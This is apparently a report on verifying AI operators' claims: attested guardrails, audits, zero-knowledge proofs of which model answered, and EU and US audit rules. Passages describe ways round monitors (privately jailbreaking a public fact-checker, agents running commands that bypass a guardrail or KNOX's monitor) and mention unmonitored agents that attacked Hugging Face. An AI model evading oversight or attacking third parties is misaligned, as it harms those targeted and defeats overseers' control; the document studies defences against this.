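Jin and colleagues tested the system with two guardrails. The first, Llama Guard 3, is an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They ran it on ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real conversations with chatbots. The second, Loki, is an open-source fact-checker that extracts the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence. They ran it on a set of factual questions.

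The researchers then tampered with the system as a dishonest developer might. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the checks caught every change. This is good evidence that they implemented the design correctly. They did not simulate a developer who leaves the code alone and looks for a way to fool the guardrail, so the tests do not show how the system would fare against one.

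| Task | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 30% |
| Answer to a ToxicChat message | 2.8 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 28% |
| Answer to a factual question | 2.4 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 25% |

These are averages, and individual times varied widely. The extra time comes from encryption and from the additional programs that carry network traffic in and out of the enclave. Creating an attestation took about 100 milliseconds and checking one took 5. A user would hardly notice these delays or the slower answers. The fact-checker is much more noticeable because it takes over eight times as long as writing the answer, and it would be slow without an enclave too.

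The enclave needs a larger machine because its whole system has to fit in memory. AWS charges $0.192 an hour for the one the researchers used, 18.5 times the $0.0104 it charges for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. That comes to roughly $140 a month instead of $7.50, which a business could afford but a hobbyist might not.

### A guardrail that misses almost half

The researchers also measured how often the guardrails were right. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that a guardrail flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low:

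```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

On unsafe messages, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54, so its F1 was 0.56. For every 100 unsafe messages, it caught 54 and wrongly flagged about 38 harmless ones. Loki caught 81% of the false answers but also rejected 39% of the true ones.

If Llama Guard 3 wrongly approved an answer, the attestation for that answer would still be valid. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that developers should not advertise proof of execution as proof of safety. The attestation is evidence on the first of the five questions, which program and rules ran, but provides almost none on the fifth, whether the behaviour was acceptable.

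Newer guardrails do better. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared many of them in *REALGUARD*. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 had a similar F1 of 0.54, while the best newer model reached 0.83. But Llama Guard 3 scored 0.99 on HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and a developer could truthfully quote that figure even to users whose messages look more like ToxicChat's.

Attestation cannot improve any of these figures. Most guardrails of this type calculate a score and block at a threshold that someone chooses. A stricter threshold misses fewer harmful messages but blocks more harmless ones. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies a classical result in statistics to show that there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors for any given body of information, and that no wrapper around the same information can beat it. Ray adds that tests on fixed examples may not predict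 how a guardrail performs with a live agent, since a blocked agent may try something else.

Proving that a guardrail is right would be a much bigger step. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) attempted this for three small classifiers that the researchers had trained to detect toxic text. A classifier turns each message into a list of numbers, so they marked out regions of numbers that represent harmful messages and calculated whether the classifier would flag every point in them. In every set-up they tried, at least one point got through. Such points may not match any sentence a person could type, so they are less alarming than real missed messages, but they still rule out a guarantee for those regions.

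### What a dishonest developer gains from a public guardrail

The proof is meaningful because the guardrail's code is public. If the code were secret, a user could confirm that some program with a particular hash had run, but not that it checked anything.

Publishing the fact-checker also helps a developer who wants to cheat. The developer of ALICE Finance Copilot could run a copy and rewrite the secret instructions until exaggerated forecasts pass. This is a jailbreak, an input written to get past a model's safeguards. Attackers usually have to jailbreak a guardrail through a live service, where they may be detected, but this developer could make thousands of attempts in private. The developer could then launch the bot with a genuine proof, and users would trust it more than if it had none.

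Keeping the guardrail secret from the developer would make this harder, but someone else would then have to write it, and users would have to trust them. Jin and colleagues kept the guardrail open and accepted the risk.

The wrapper could also have a flaw that lets the agent bypass the guardrail, for example by running its own commands inside the enclave. The measurement would still match, because it does not cover the agent. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as instructions, and not programs. In *ClawGuard*, a company blog post about the software, Jin calls the software a research prototype and says its assurance applies only to enclaves where an agent cannot run arbitrary commands.

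A valid proof also covers only the answer it accompanies. In the demonstration, the bot provides one when the user asks or when the agent judges the question important. A dishonest developer could run a guarded copy of the bot for people who ask for proof and an unguarded copy for everyone else. To protect users from this, their software would have to reject every answer without a valid proof, as iPhones reject unlisted servers.

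### Attesting a test result instead

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used the same AWS technology to prove a different claim, how a model scored on a safety test when the company that owns it and the auditor don't trust each other. The company doesn't want to share the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the auditor doesn't want to share the test questions because the company could train the model to answer them.

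The protocol has three stages:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave makes a compressed version and attests that it came from the original.
2. The company and the auditor each encrypt their material for a new enclave, which runs the test and releases only the overall score. The attestation ties that score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and goes into a public log.
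3. When someone uses the model, another enclave loads it and stops if its hash does not match the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the model, its score, the question and the answer.

| | Proof-of-Guardrail | Attestable Audits |
|---|---|---|
| What stays secret | The agent's instructions | The model's weights and the test questions |
| What the user can verify | The named guardrail checked this answer | The model that wrote this answer got this score |
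| What remains unknown | Whether the guardrail judged correctly | Whether anything checked this answer, and whether it is safe |
| What happens after an update | A new agent needs no new test | A new model needs a new test |

A score gives the user some idea of how often the model goes wrong, which a guardrail's attestation does not. But if a model writes toxic text in 2% of test cases, the answer on the screen could still be toxic.

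The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 500 prompts from each of three tests. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the uncompressed model on a graphics processor produced 202. Schnabl and colleagues report that the cost was 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this figure compares it with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. By their prices, the enclave cost 5.80 dollars per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's 0.12 dollars.

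The compressed model also answered fewer general knowledge questions correctly, 51.4% against 58.9% for the original, although their rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could audit the compressed version and offer the original to the public. The attestation would prove that the compressed version came from the original but not that the two behave alike, so a cautious regulator should insist on testing the version that people use.

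The slowness came mostly from the lack of a graphics processor in AWS's enclaves. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) avoided it by combining Intel's protected environment with an NVIDIA graphics processor that has similar protection. Running models this way added less than 7% overhead in earlier measurements, and KNOX's own attestations added less than 1%.

### Who must still be trusted

AWS, the cloud provider, measures the wrapper and signs the attestation, so it could sign a false one. Jin and colleagues accept this risk because the developer already rents AWS's machines, and trusting AWS removes the need for a separate auditor. As with the lender's rented servers, the developer cannot easily tamper with the hardware, and AWS has little reason to help it do so. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation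 to trust, but a break in any one maker's hardware could expose the secret model or test questions.

The experiment used Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to other companies' computers, so the guardrail's verdict came from outside the enclave. The attested program can confirm that it is contacting the genuine service, but it cannot check what that service does. OpenRouter explains on its page for a later version of Llama Guard that different companies host the same model, and that it chooses among them by price or speed. If one of them ran a cheaper model instead, the attestation would look the same. The experiment therefore proved that the wrapper asked for a verdict and used the reply, but not that Llama Guard 3 wrote it. GPT-5.1 also ran outside the enclave, but replacing it with another model would matter less, because the guardrail is supposed to catch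 bad answers from any model.

KNOX, a sandbox in which regulators could watch an agent before release, closes this gap by also running the judging model inside the protected hardware and attesting the hash of its weights. Before each tool call, a monitor compares the call with a plan that a separate model wrote from the user's request. In tests, the monitor caught every departure from the plan. It also asks the judging model whether each disclosure of personal data complies with privacy law. The judging model blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the three agents tested, but only 82% of those by the third. Duddu and colleagues describe the judging model's accuracy as "empirically evaluated and not proven".

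A program that the agent starts can take actions that KNOX's monitor never receives, so filters in the operating system have to stop them. In a test of 100 forbidden actions, the monitor alone stopped 74, and the filters were needed for the other 26. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware's attestation does not directly show that the filters were installed, and they leave the fix to future work.

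Few people who chat with a bot will read a guardrail's source code, and Jin and colleagues expect them to rely on the judgement of a community of researchers, informed by shared tests and attempts to break each guardrail. The comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that this community would struggle to agree on the best guardrail. One newer guardrail, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.83 on ToxicChat at its lenient setting and 0.69 at its strict one, but on another set of messages the lenient setting scored 0.76 and the strict one 0.91.

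*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a more formal arrangement, in which a central hub accepts a proof only if the program's hash is on a register of audited code. Whoever keeps the register would have a role like the one browser makers have with certificates. They would have to remove a guardrail promptly once someone publishes a way around it, because old proofs would still pass every technical check.

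Duddu and colleagues suggest a simpler measure: regulators could approve an agent if the share of its actions that the monitor blocks stays below a limit. This would work for the comparison with the plan, which is exact, but it would work badly for the judging model, because a judge that overlooks violations also blocks very little, so its agent would pass. The regulator would first need to test the judge on examples with known answers. An attestable audit of the judge, with questions that no developer has seen, could put a score next to each hash on the register.

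## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced an output

In the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment, a company outside the enclave supplied the guardrail's verdicts, and nobody could confirm which model had produced them. Anyone who pays to use an AI model over the internet has the same problem. A provider could advertise and charge for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but answer with the 70-billion version, or with a quantized copy of the larger model, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is cheaper to run. The lender in the opening example could similarly get a regulator's approval for one credit model and then use another.

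### Detecting a swapped model from outside

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers could detect such a swap. In earlier work, a classifier trained on samples of text had distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same series about 80% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues trained four classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized copies, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance.

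Other tests had their own weaknesses:

- **Asking the model.** Models usually gave their family name and developer, but they answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually changed the name as well.
- **Setting an exam.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.
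- **Comparing many answers statistically.** This worked better for larger models, but it was no better than chance once the provider swapped only a fifth of the answers.
- **Comparing log probabilities.** These are the scores a model gives to possible next words, and they were the strongest evidence. But four of eleven providers did not supply them in March 2025, and the customer needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison.

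Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test worked reliably against a determined provider, and they favoured hardware attestation, which reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a newer test that takes fewer resources to run. It is designed for relays, services that pass customers' requests to other companies' models. The researchers tried it on 16 models from ten families, and it also estimates what share of requests a relay diverts to a different model. Such a test can provide evidence against a service as a whole, but it would do little to help a court determine which model wrote a particular answer.

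Auditors also have reason to care which model produced an output. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that outside evaluations of a model stop being valid if the company modifies it and runs the new version.

### What the provider proves

A cryptographic proof can cover a single answer. The provider first publishes a commitment c to the model's weights, W. For a question x and an answer y, it then proves this statement:

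```
I know weights W such that
    commit(W) = c   and   F(W, x) = y
```

F is the whole calculation that turns weights and a question into an answer. The verifier has the commitment c, the question x and the answer y, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, the weights W stay secret. An honest provider can always produce a valid proof, and a provider making a false claim has almost no chance of producing one. A provider that answered with a cheaper model could not prove that y came from the committed model, because the cheaper model's weights do not match c.

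To make such a proof, the provider has to rewrite the model as arithmetic that a verifier can check. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and passing the results through simple functions such as max(0, x). The rewriting has three parts.

1. Every weight and intermediate value becomes a whole number, with a fixed rule for each rounding.
2. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number p, which keeps the numbers small. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, uses p = 2,130,706,433.
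3. Functions such as max(0, x) become lookups in a public table. The pairs (−2, 0) and (3, 3) are in the table for max(0, x), and (−2, 5) is not.

Because 5 and p + 5 have the same remainder when divided by p, a prover could swap one for the other and still satisfy the equations. The proof must therefore also show that every value stays below a safe limit. Solberg tested forgeries of this kind and found two that would have passed if the limits had been slightly looser.

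The provider then runs the model, records every intermediate value and commits to the record. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's record contains about 600 billion numbers. The provider has to convince the verifier that all of them follow the rules without the verifier reading them.

### Checking a product with random numbers

Random checks make this possible. Suppose a prover claims that A times B equals C:

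```
A = [1 2]     B = [5 6]     C = [19 22]
    [3 4]         [7 8]         [43 50]
```

Instead of redoing the multiplication, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies both sides of the claim by them:

```
B × (1, 2)   = (5×1 + 6×2,   7×1 + 8×2)   = (17, 23)
A × (17, 23) = (1×17 + 2×23, 3×17 + 4×23) = (63, 143)
C × (1, 2)   = (19×1 + 22×2, 43×1 + 50×2) = (63, 143)
```

The results match. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last line would end in 43 + 102 = 145, and the check would fail.

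A false product can pass by luck. With 51 in place of 50, the error disappears only if the second random number is 0. In general, a false C has at least one wrong entry. Whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of the number that multiplies this entry can cancel the error. If the verifier picks each number from N equally likely values, a false product therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/N. If the verifier picks only from 0 and 1, that probability is up to 50% per round, and twenty independent rounds reduce it to less than one in a million. If the verifier picks from all the remainders that Solberg's prime allows, the probability is less than one in two billion after one round.

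Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while checking the result takes 3n². The check is slower for the example above, taking 12 multiplications instead of 8. But for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

The prover must fix C before learning the random numbers. A prover who knew they would be 1 and 2 could claim a bottom row of 45 and 49, since 45 + 2×49 is also 143. Usually no verifier is present to choose the numbers, so the prover calculates them by hashing everything it has committed to so far. Any change to C changes the numbers too.

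The lender's regulator also can't see one of the matrices, because it contains the secret weights. Modern systems therefore use more elaborate checks built on the same idea. Sable uses the sumcheck protocol, which takes 30 rounds to reduce a claim about the sum of a billion terms to a claim about one randomly chosen point. The prover then uses its commitment to prove that final claim. Solberg calculates that a false claim has about one chance in 10³¹ of passing.

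### ZKMLOps and the credit-risk audit

Proof methods alone do not give an auditor a procedure to follow. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, software built to provide one. (MLOps is the industry's name for running machine-learning systems.) The software calls existing proof programs, stores the files they need and ensures the steps happen in order.

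The paper's example resembles the lender's case. A financial institution has to show an auditing company that its credit-risk scores come from the approved model but wants to keep the model secret.

1. The institution's staff write down the purpose of the audit, the model, the proof method and that method's known weaknesses.
2. A proof program converts the model into arithmetic. ZKMLOps hashes the result together with the weights and lookup tables, and this hash is the commitment.
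3. The institution gives the auditor a key for checking proofs.
4. The institution produces a proof that the committed model gave a particular score. The proof also shows that the input belongs to an approved set, for which the auditor has the root of a Merkle tree.
5. The auditor checks the proof, and the audit ends with "compliant" or "non compliant".

The example is illustrative and involved no real institution. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured the computing resources the proofs required on a desktop computer, using small models and two proof programs, ezkl and snarkjs.

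| Model | Parameters | Proof program | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model predicting income | 110 | ezkl | 0.61 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 33 KB |
| The same | 110 | snarkjs | 0.41 seconds | 0.33 seconds | 21 KB |
| Neural network for credit risk | 7,800 | ezkl | 0.74 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 21 KB |

The income model runs in 4.7 millionths of a second without a proof. Proving with ezkl took about 130,000 times as long, or roughly 0.6 seconds, so a lender that refuses a few hundred people a day could prove every refusal in a few minutes.

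The researchers also ran five image classifiers with between 0.4 and 3.5 million parameters. Each took just under 8 seconds to prove, although the largest needs thirty times as many multiplications as the smallest, because, they explain, ezkl had padded all five to the same size. They ran each classifier only once, to test the software around the proofs, so these times are a poor guide to how proving time grows with model size.

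Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs when an auditor asks about individual decisions, wants to check the evidence months later and does not want to rely on a chip maker. They prefer hardware attestation when the auditor is willing to rely on the chip maker, and random sampling when a system makes decisions continuously. They accept the risk that a large quantum computer could one day forge ezkl's proofs, because credit audits rarely cover decisions more than ten years old.

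The proof covers the converted model, whose results can differ from the original's by up to about 0.1%. On a score of 600 that is 0.6 points, which could matter to an applicant right at the cut-off.

A more serious limit is what the researchers call the deployment integrity gap. The lender could commit to the approved model, prove its scores whenever an auditor asks, and use a different model for real customers. In the paper's example, the proofs cover only a test set validated by a regulator, not any real applicant. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest closing the gap with hardware attestation of the live service, or with a hash chain of every input and output. For one refused applicant, it is simpler to demand a proof for the exact application and score behind the refusal letter. A valid proof would show that the approved model gives this applicant that score, whatever other models the lender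 runs.

### The largest models so far

Credit scoring needs only small models, but a lender that uses a language model to read applications would need much larger proofs. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Two systems from November 2026 go well beyond that.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from StarkWare and several universities. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only part of its network, about 17 billion parameters, for each token. Solberg's Sable proved outputs of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba that uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token.

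| | FlashProve | Sable, shorter text | Sable, longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Proving time on one graphics processor | 223 seconds for 24 requests | 92.5 seconds | 397.5 seconds |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB | 362 MB |
| Checking time on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No | No |

The verifier does not need a graphics processor or a copy of the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the provider needs 39 minutes to prepare a commitment that covers about 16 million requests. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model with standard software. Solberg's comparison with standard software gives a factor of about 90, and he puts the cost at 6.4 cents for the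 shorter text. A lender with a thousand refusals a month could afford to prove each one, but a company whose chatbot has millions of users could not afford to prove every answer.

Progress has been fast. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Proving at this scale still requires graphics processors. When *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) re-ran one prover on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, the prover handled 57 tokens a minute for a model with only 270 million parameters.

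By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but it would not detect that the provider had cut the reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop, but its proofs leak information about the weights. After about 20,000 proofs, someone could reconstruct the model, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

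Confidence in a proof also depends on the program that checks it. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove the protocol's security properties and to write a slow reference checker. The Lean proofs do not cover the fast checker that customers would use, although it agreed with the reference checker on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that a person still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they match the design.

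### Re-running a random sample

An auditor who can run the model could check some answers by repeating the calculation, which takes no more computation than producing them did. The operator first commits to all its questions and answers, for example by giving the auditor the root of a Merkle tree. The auditor then picks some at random, and the operator has to reveal them.

If a share f of the answers is false, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is:

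```
1 − (1 − f)ⁿ
```

If 1% of answers are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one false answer with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A sample of 300 works nearly as well for ten million answers as for ten thousand. Rarer fraud needs more checks. If only one answer in a thousand is false, 300 checks find one only 26% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. If the lender falsified a single refusal among a million answers, a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it, so the refused applicant would need a proof for that particular answer.

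The order of the steps is essential here too, because if the auditor names the sample before the operator commits, the operator can run the genuine model for those questions only. The operator must also be unable to influence the draw. If the sample depends only on a hash of the operator's own data, the operator can make trivial changes to the data until the draw misses the false answers. Drawing the sample with a random number that an outsider publishes after the commitment prevents this.

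An auditor who is not allowed to have the weights can ask for proofs of the sampled answers instead. ZKMLOps supports this and records the answers outside the sample in a hash chain. For the income model, proving one answer in ten reduced the average time from about 600 milliseconds to 59. The measurements for one answer in a thousand are less useful because they used only 300 inputs. The neural network's average time was lower than with no proofs at all, presumably because no answers were selected for proof.

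Sampling can also take place within a single answer. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to a whole run of a language model and proves only some randomly chosen layers. The paper applies this to models as large as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, but it reports only one run at that size, and its proofs chose the layers without an outside source of random numbers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) drops most of the proof. The prover commits to every intermediate value, then reveals the values and weights along a random path through the network. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a full proof. Checking one path gives the auditor a much weaker guarantee, since the prover may have cheated elsewhere, and every check reveals some of the weights.

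### When the same question gets different answers

Re-running a model to check its answer is useful only if an honest operator would get the same answer again, and with language models this often fails. Providers usually let the model choose randomly among likely next tokens, so that its replies vary. Even without this, replies can differ because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add in a different order depending on how many requests it handles at once. If this changes one token, every later token can change too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers with the random choice turned off, and the replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

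This variation can hide fraud. Suppose 5% of an honest operator's answers do not match when an auditor re-runs them. A sample of 300 answers would then contain about 15 mismatches. A sample from an operator that also falsified 1% of its answers would contain about 18, a difference that chance alone often produces.

Proof systems avoid the problem by fixing the whole computation in advance. They use whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result whatever order the operations run in. In Sable, the random choices come from a number that the customer supplies, so the provider cannot keep rerunning the model to get the answer it wants.

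The provider then has to serve the whole-number version of the model to its customers, because a proof about that version does not cover another version's output. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of 192 replies from ordinary software, none matched the whole-number model's most likely token at every position. This is expected because FlashProve's version disagrees with the ordinary model at roughly 7% to 9% of positions. Even at 7%, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout.

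Solberg measured how much this reduces quality. His whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary version 86% of the time. It scored 81.8% instead of 83.2% on the general knowledge test and 88.0% instead of 88.6% on school mathematics problems. Most customers would probably accept that loss in return for a proof, but an ordinary quantized copy loses less quality.

The other approach is to tolerate small differences instead of requiring the model to write the same reply twice. An auditor can feed a recorded reply back into the model and check that each token was among those the model rated highly. But this leaves the operator some freedom to steer the wording, and a quantized copy of the advertised model would be the hardest substitution to detect.

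### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof is very strong evidence of which model produced an answer, but like an attested guardrail, it is almost no evidence of whether the answer was fair. Someone also has to connect the commitment c to the model that the regulator approved. If the model is open, anyone can do this by downloading the weights and recalculating Sable's commitment. If the model is secret, the regulator would need something like an attestable audit that ties its test score to c.

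Like a rules engine, the proof also doesn't check whether its inputs are true, so a score calculated from an understated income would pass. The applicant can catch this if the lender has to show them x along with the score. But x has to contain the model's entire input, including any hidden instructions like the one for ALICE Finance Copilot to promote ALICE shares. A provider that wants to keep its instructions secret would at least have to commit to them.

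Finally, a set of valid proofs can omit decisions just as a log can. If the lender used a second program to refuse some applicants, their letters would come without proofs, but the applicants would notice only if someone had told them to expect a proof.

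## What laws and audit proposals ask AI operators to show

An applicant wouldn't notice that a refusal letter lacked a proof unless they expected one, and a law could create that expectation. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs of certain AI systems but doesn't require anything that would let an outsider confirm that the logs are true.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used to assess people's creditworthiness, so they would cover the lender's AI. *Article 12* requires developers to build these systems so that they can record events automatically for as long as they exist. The recorded events must help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially, track its performance after its sale, and monitor it in use.

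The article lists specific records for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a face in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a credit model, the developer decides which events meet the general description.

Article 19 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.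 The lender is the deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the model rather than buying it from a vendor, in which case the vendor is the provider.

Under Article 21, a provider must give access to the logs to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and the authority must treat the contents as confidential. An applicant has no right to the logs. Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the lender to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but the lender writes that explanation.

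None of these articles requires a hash chain, a signature or a copy outside the company. Article 15 comes closest, since it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they work, but this doesn't cover the lender's own administrators, who are authorised. A company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information can face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, but the fine deters only companies that expect to be caught. If an authority asks for the March log in September, the lender could have altered it in the meantime.

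The logging duty also applies to systems, not to individual decisions. If the lender sent some refusals from an ordinary mail-merge program with no AI, the program would have no Article 12 log, and the lender would not have broken any logging rule.

These gaps are easier to understand given that the Act treats AI much like a lift or a toy, whose manufacturer needs records to find faults and has little to gain by falsifying them. Providers of credit systems even assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Using logs this way is sensible for accidental harm, but it helps the authority much less when it suspects the company itself.

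### New dates and a late standard

The Act's logging rules were due to apply to systems like the lender's in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

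One reason for the change was that the technical standards were late. Companies don't have to follow the European standards for the Act, but the law presumes that companies that follow them comply, so a logging standard will probably determine what most logs contain. Sharif (2026) wrote in *Agent Audit Trail* in March that no such standard existed for AI agents, and proposed one as an Internet-Draft, with hash-chained records and optional signatures. Sharif is wrong to claim that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, and a company could comply without using this format or its hash chain.

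A standard could supply what the Act leaves out by having every company send its national authority a daily fingerprint of its log. Companies could still comply in other ways, so this would work best if the authorities said they would give more weight to logs whose fingerprints are held outside the company.

### Audits in Illinois and the White House Accord

Other measures rely on inspection by people. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the law requires the audits, a developer can't skip one to hide a problem. How useful the audits are to outsiders will depend on what the auditors may see and publish.

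The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers similar ground without legal force. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The National Law Review, a legal news site, describes its four layers:

1. The company has controls that monitor its models during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
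3. An external auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency supervises it. It sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing method, and the companies need not publish the results. A customer would have only the company's word that an auditor was satisfied. The company's directors would learn more, which could help if they acted. Horizon is a discouraging precedent, since Fujitsu's staff kept using their privileged access for years after auditors criticised the lack of control.

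According to the National Law Review, the Accord's main value is as a model for later legislation, a possibility its signatories left open. A law could fix the Accord's weakest point by requiring auditors to publish their conclusions.

### Four levels of assurance

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is much more specific about what auditors should see and how much anyone should rely on the result. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company. Some contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if companies adopted the proposal. But the paper also proposes rules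 that would constrain such organisations, including cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

It defines four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can use | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, the company's written statements, some interviews | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
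| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, any decision, internal messages about safety | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

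Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January they thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

They also call for audits to cover whole companies rather than single products. An auditor can find that the main product is well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. For example, an audit of OpenAI's coding agents in June 2026 would have missed the unmonitored agents that later attacked Hugging Face.

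Findings should also expire. Under the proposal, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or lose status when one of them changed. Datadog's retest of Copilot Studio supports this because it was out of date within weeks.

### Looking for what a company left out

At the two highest levels, auditors have to look for systems that the company never mentioned. One method is compute accounting, which compares the company's computing power with the work it reports. For example, a developer with 20,000 AI chips has 600,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If its records show 420,000 chip-days for training and 150,000 for answering customers, 30,000 are unexplained. They may have gone to repairs and idle time or to an undisclosed training run, and the auditor can ask the company which it was.

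The calculation fails if the company rents chips elsewhere and doesn't report them, or if some of the 420,000 went to a different model from the one in the records. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine it with physical inspections and with cryptographic evidence, such as a proof that a particular model came from a particular training run. Hardware attestation could identify the program each chip was running. They admit that compute accounting is technically hard and that auditors at the lower levels will mostly have to trust the company's figures. It is also best at detecting large uses of computing power, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably used too small a share of OpenAI's to stand out.

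People can report things that instruments don't measure. The proposal includes protected channels for whistleblowers and, at level 4, rewards for anyone who reports unaccounted computing power or theft. A secret training run needs staff, and each of them would have a reason to claim the reward. In the Horizon case, a former employee, Richard Roll, exposed Fujitsu's insertions.

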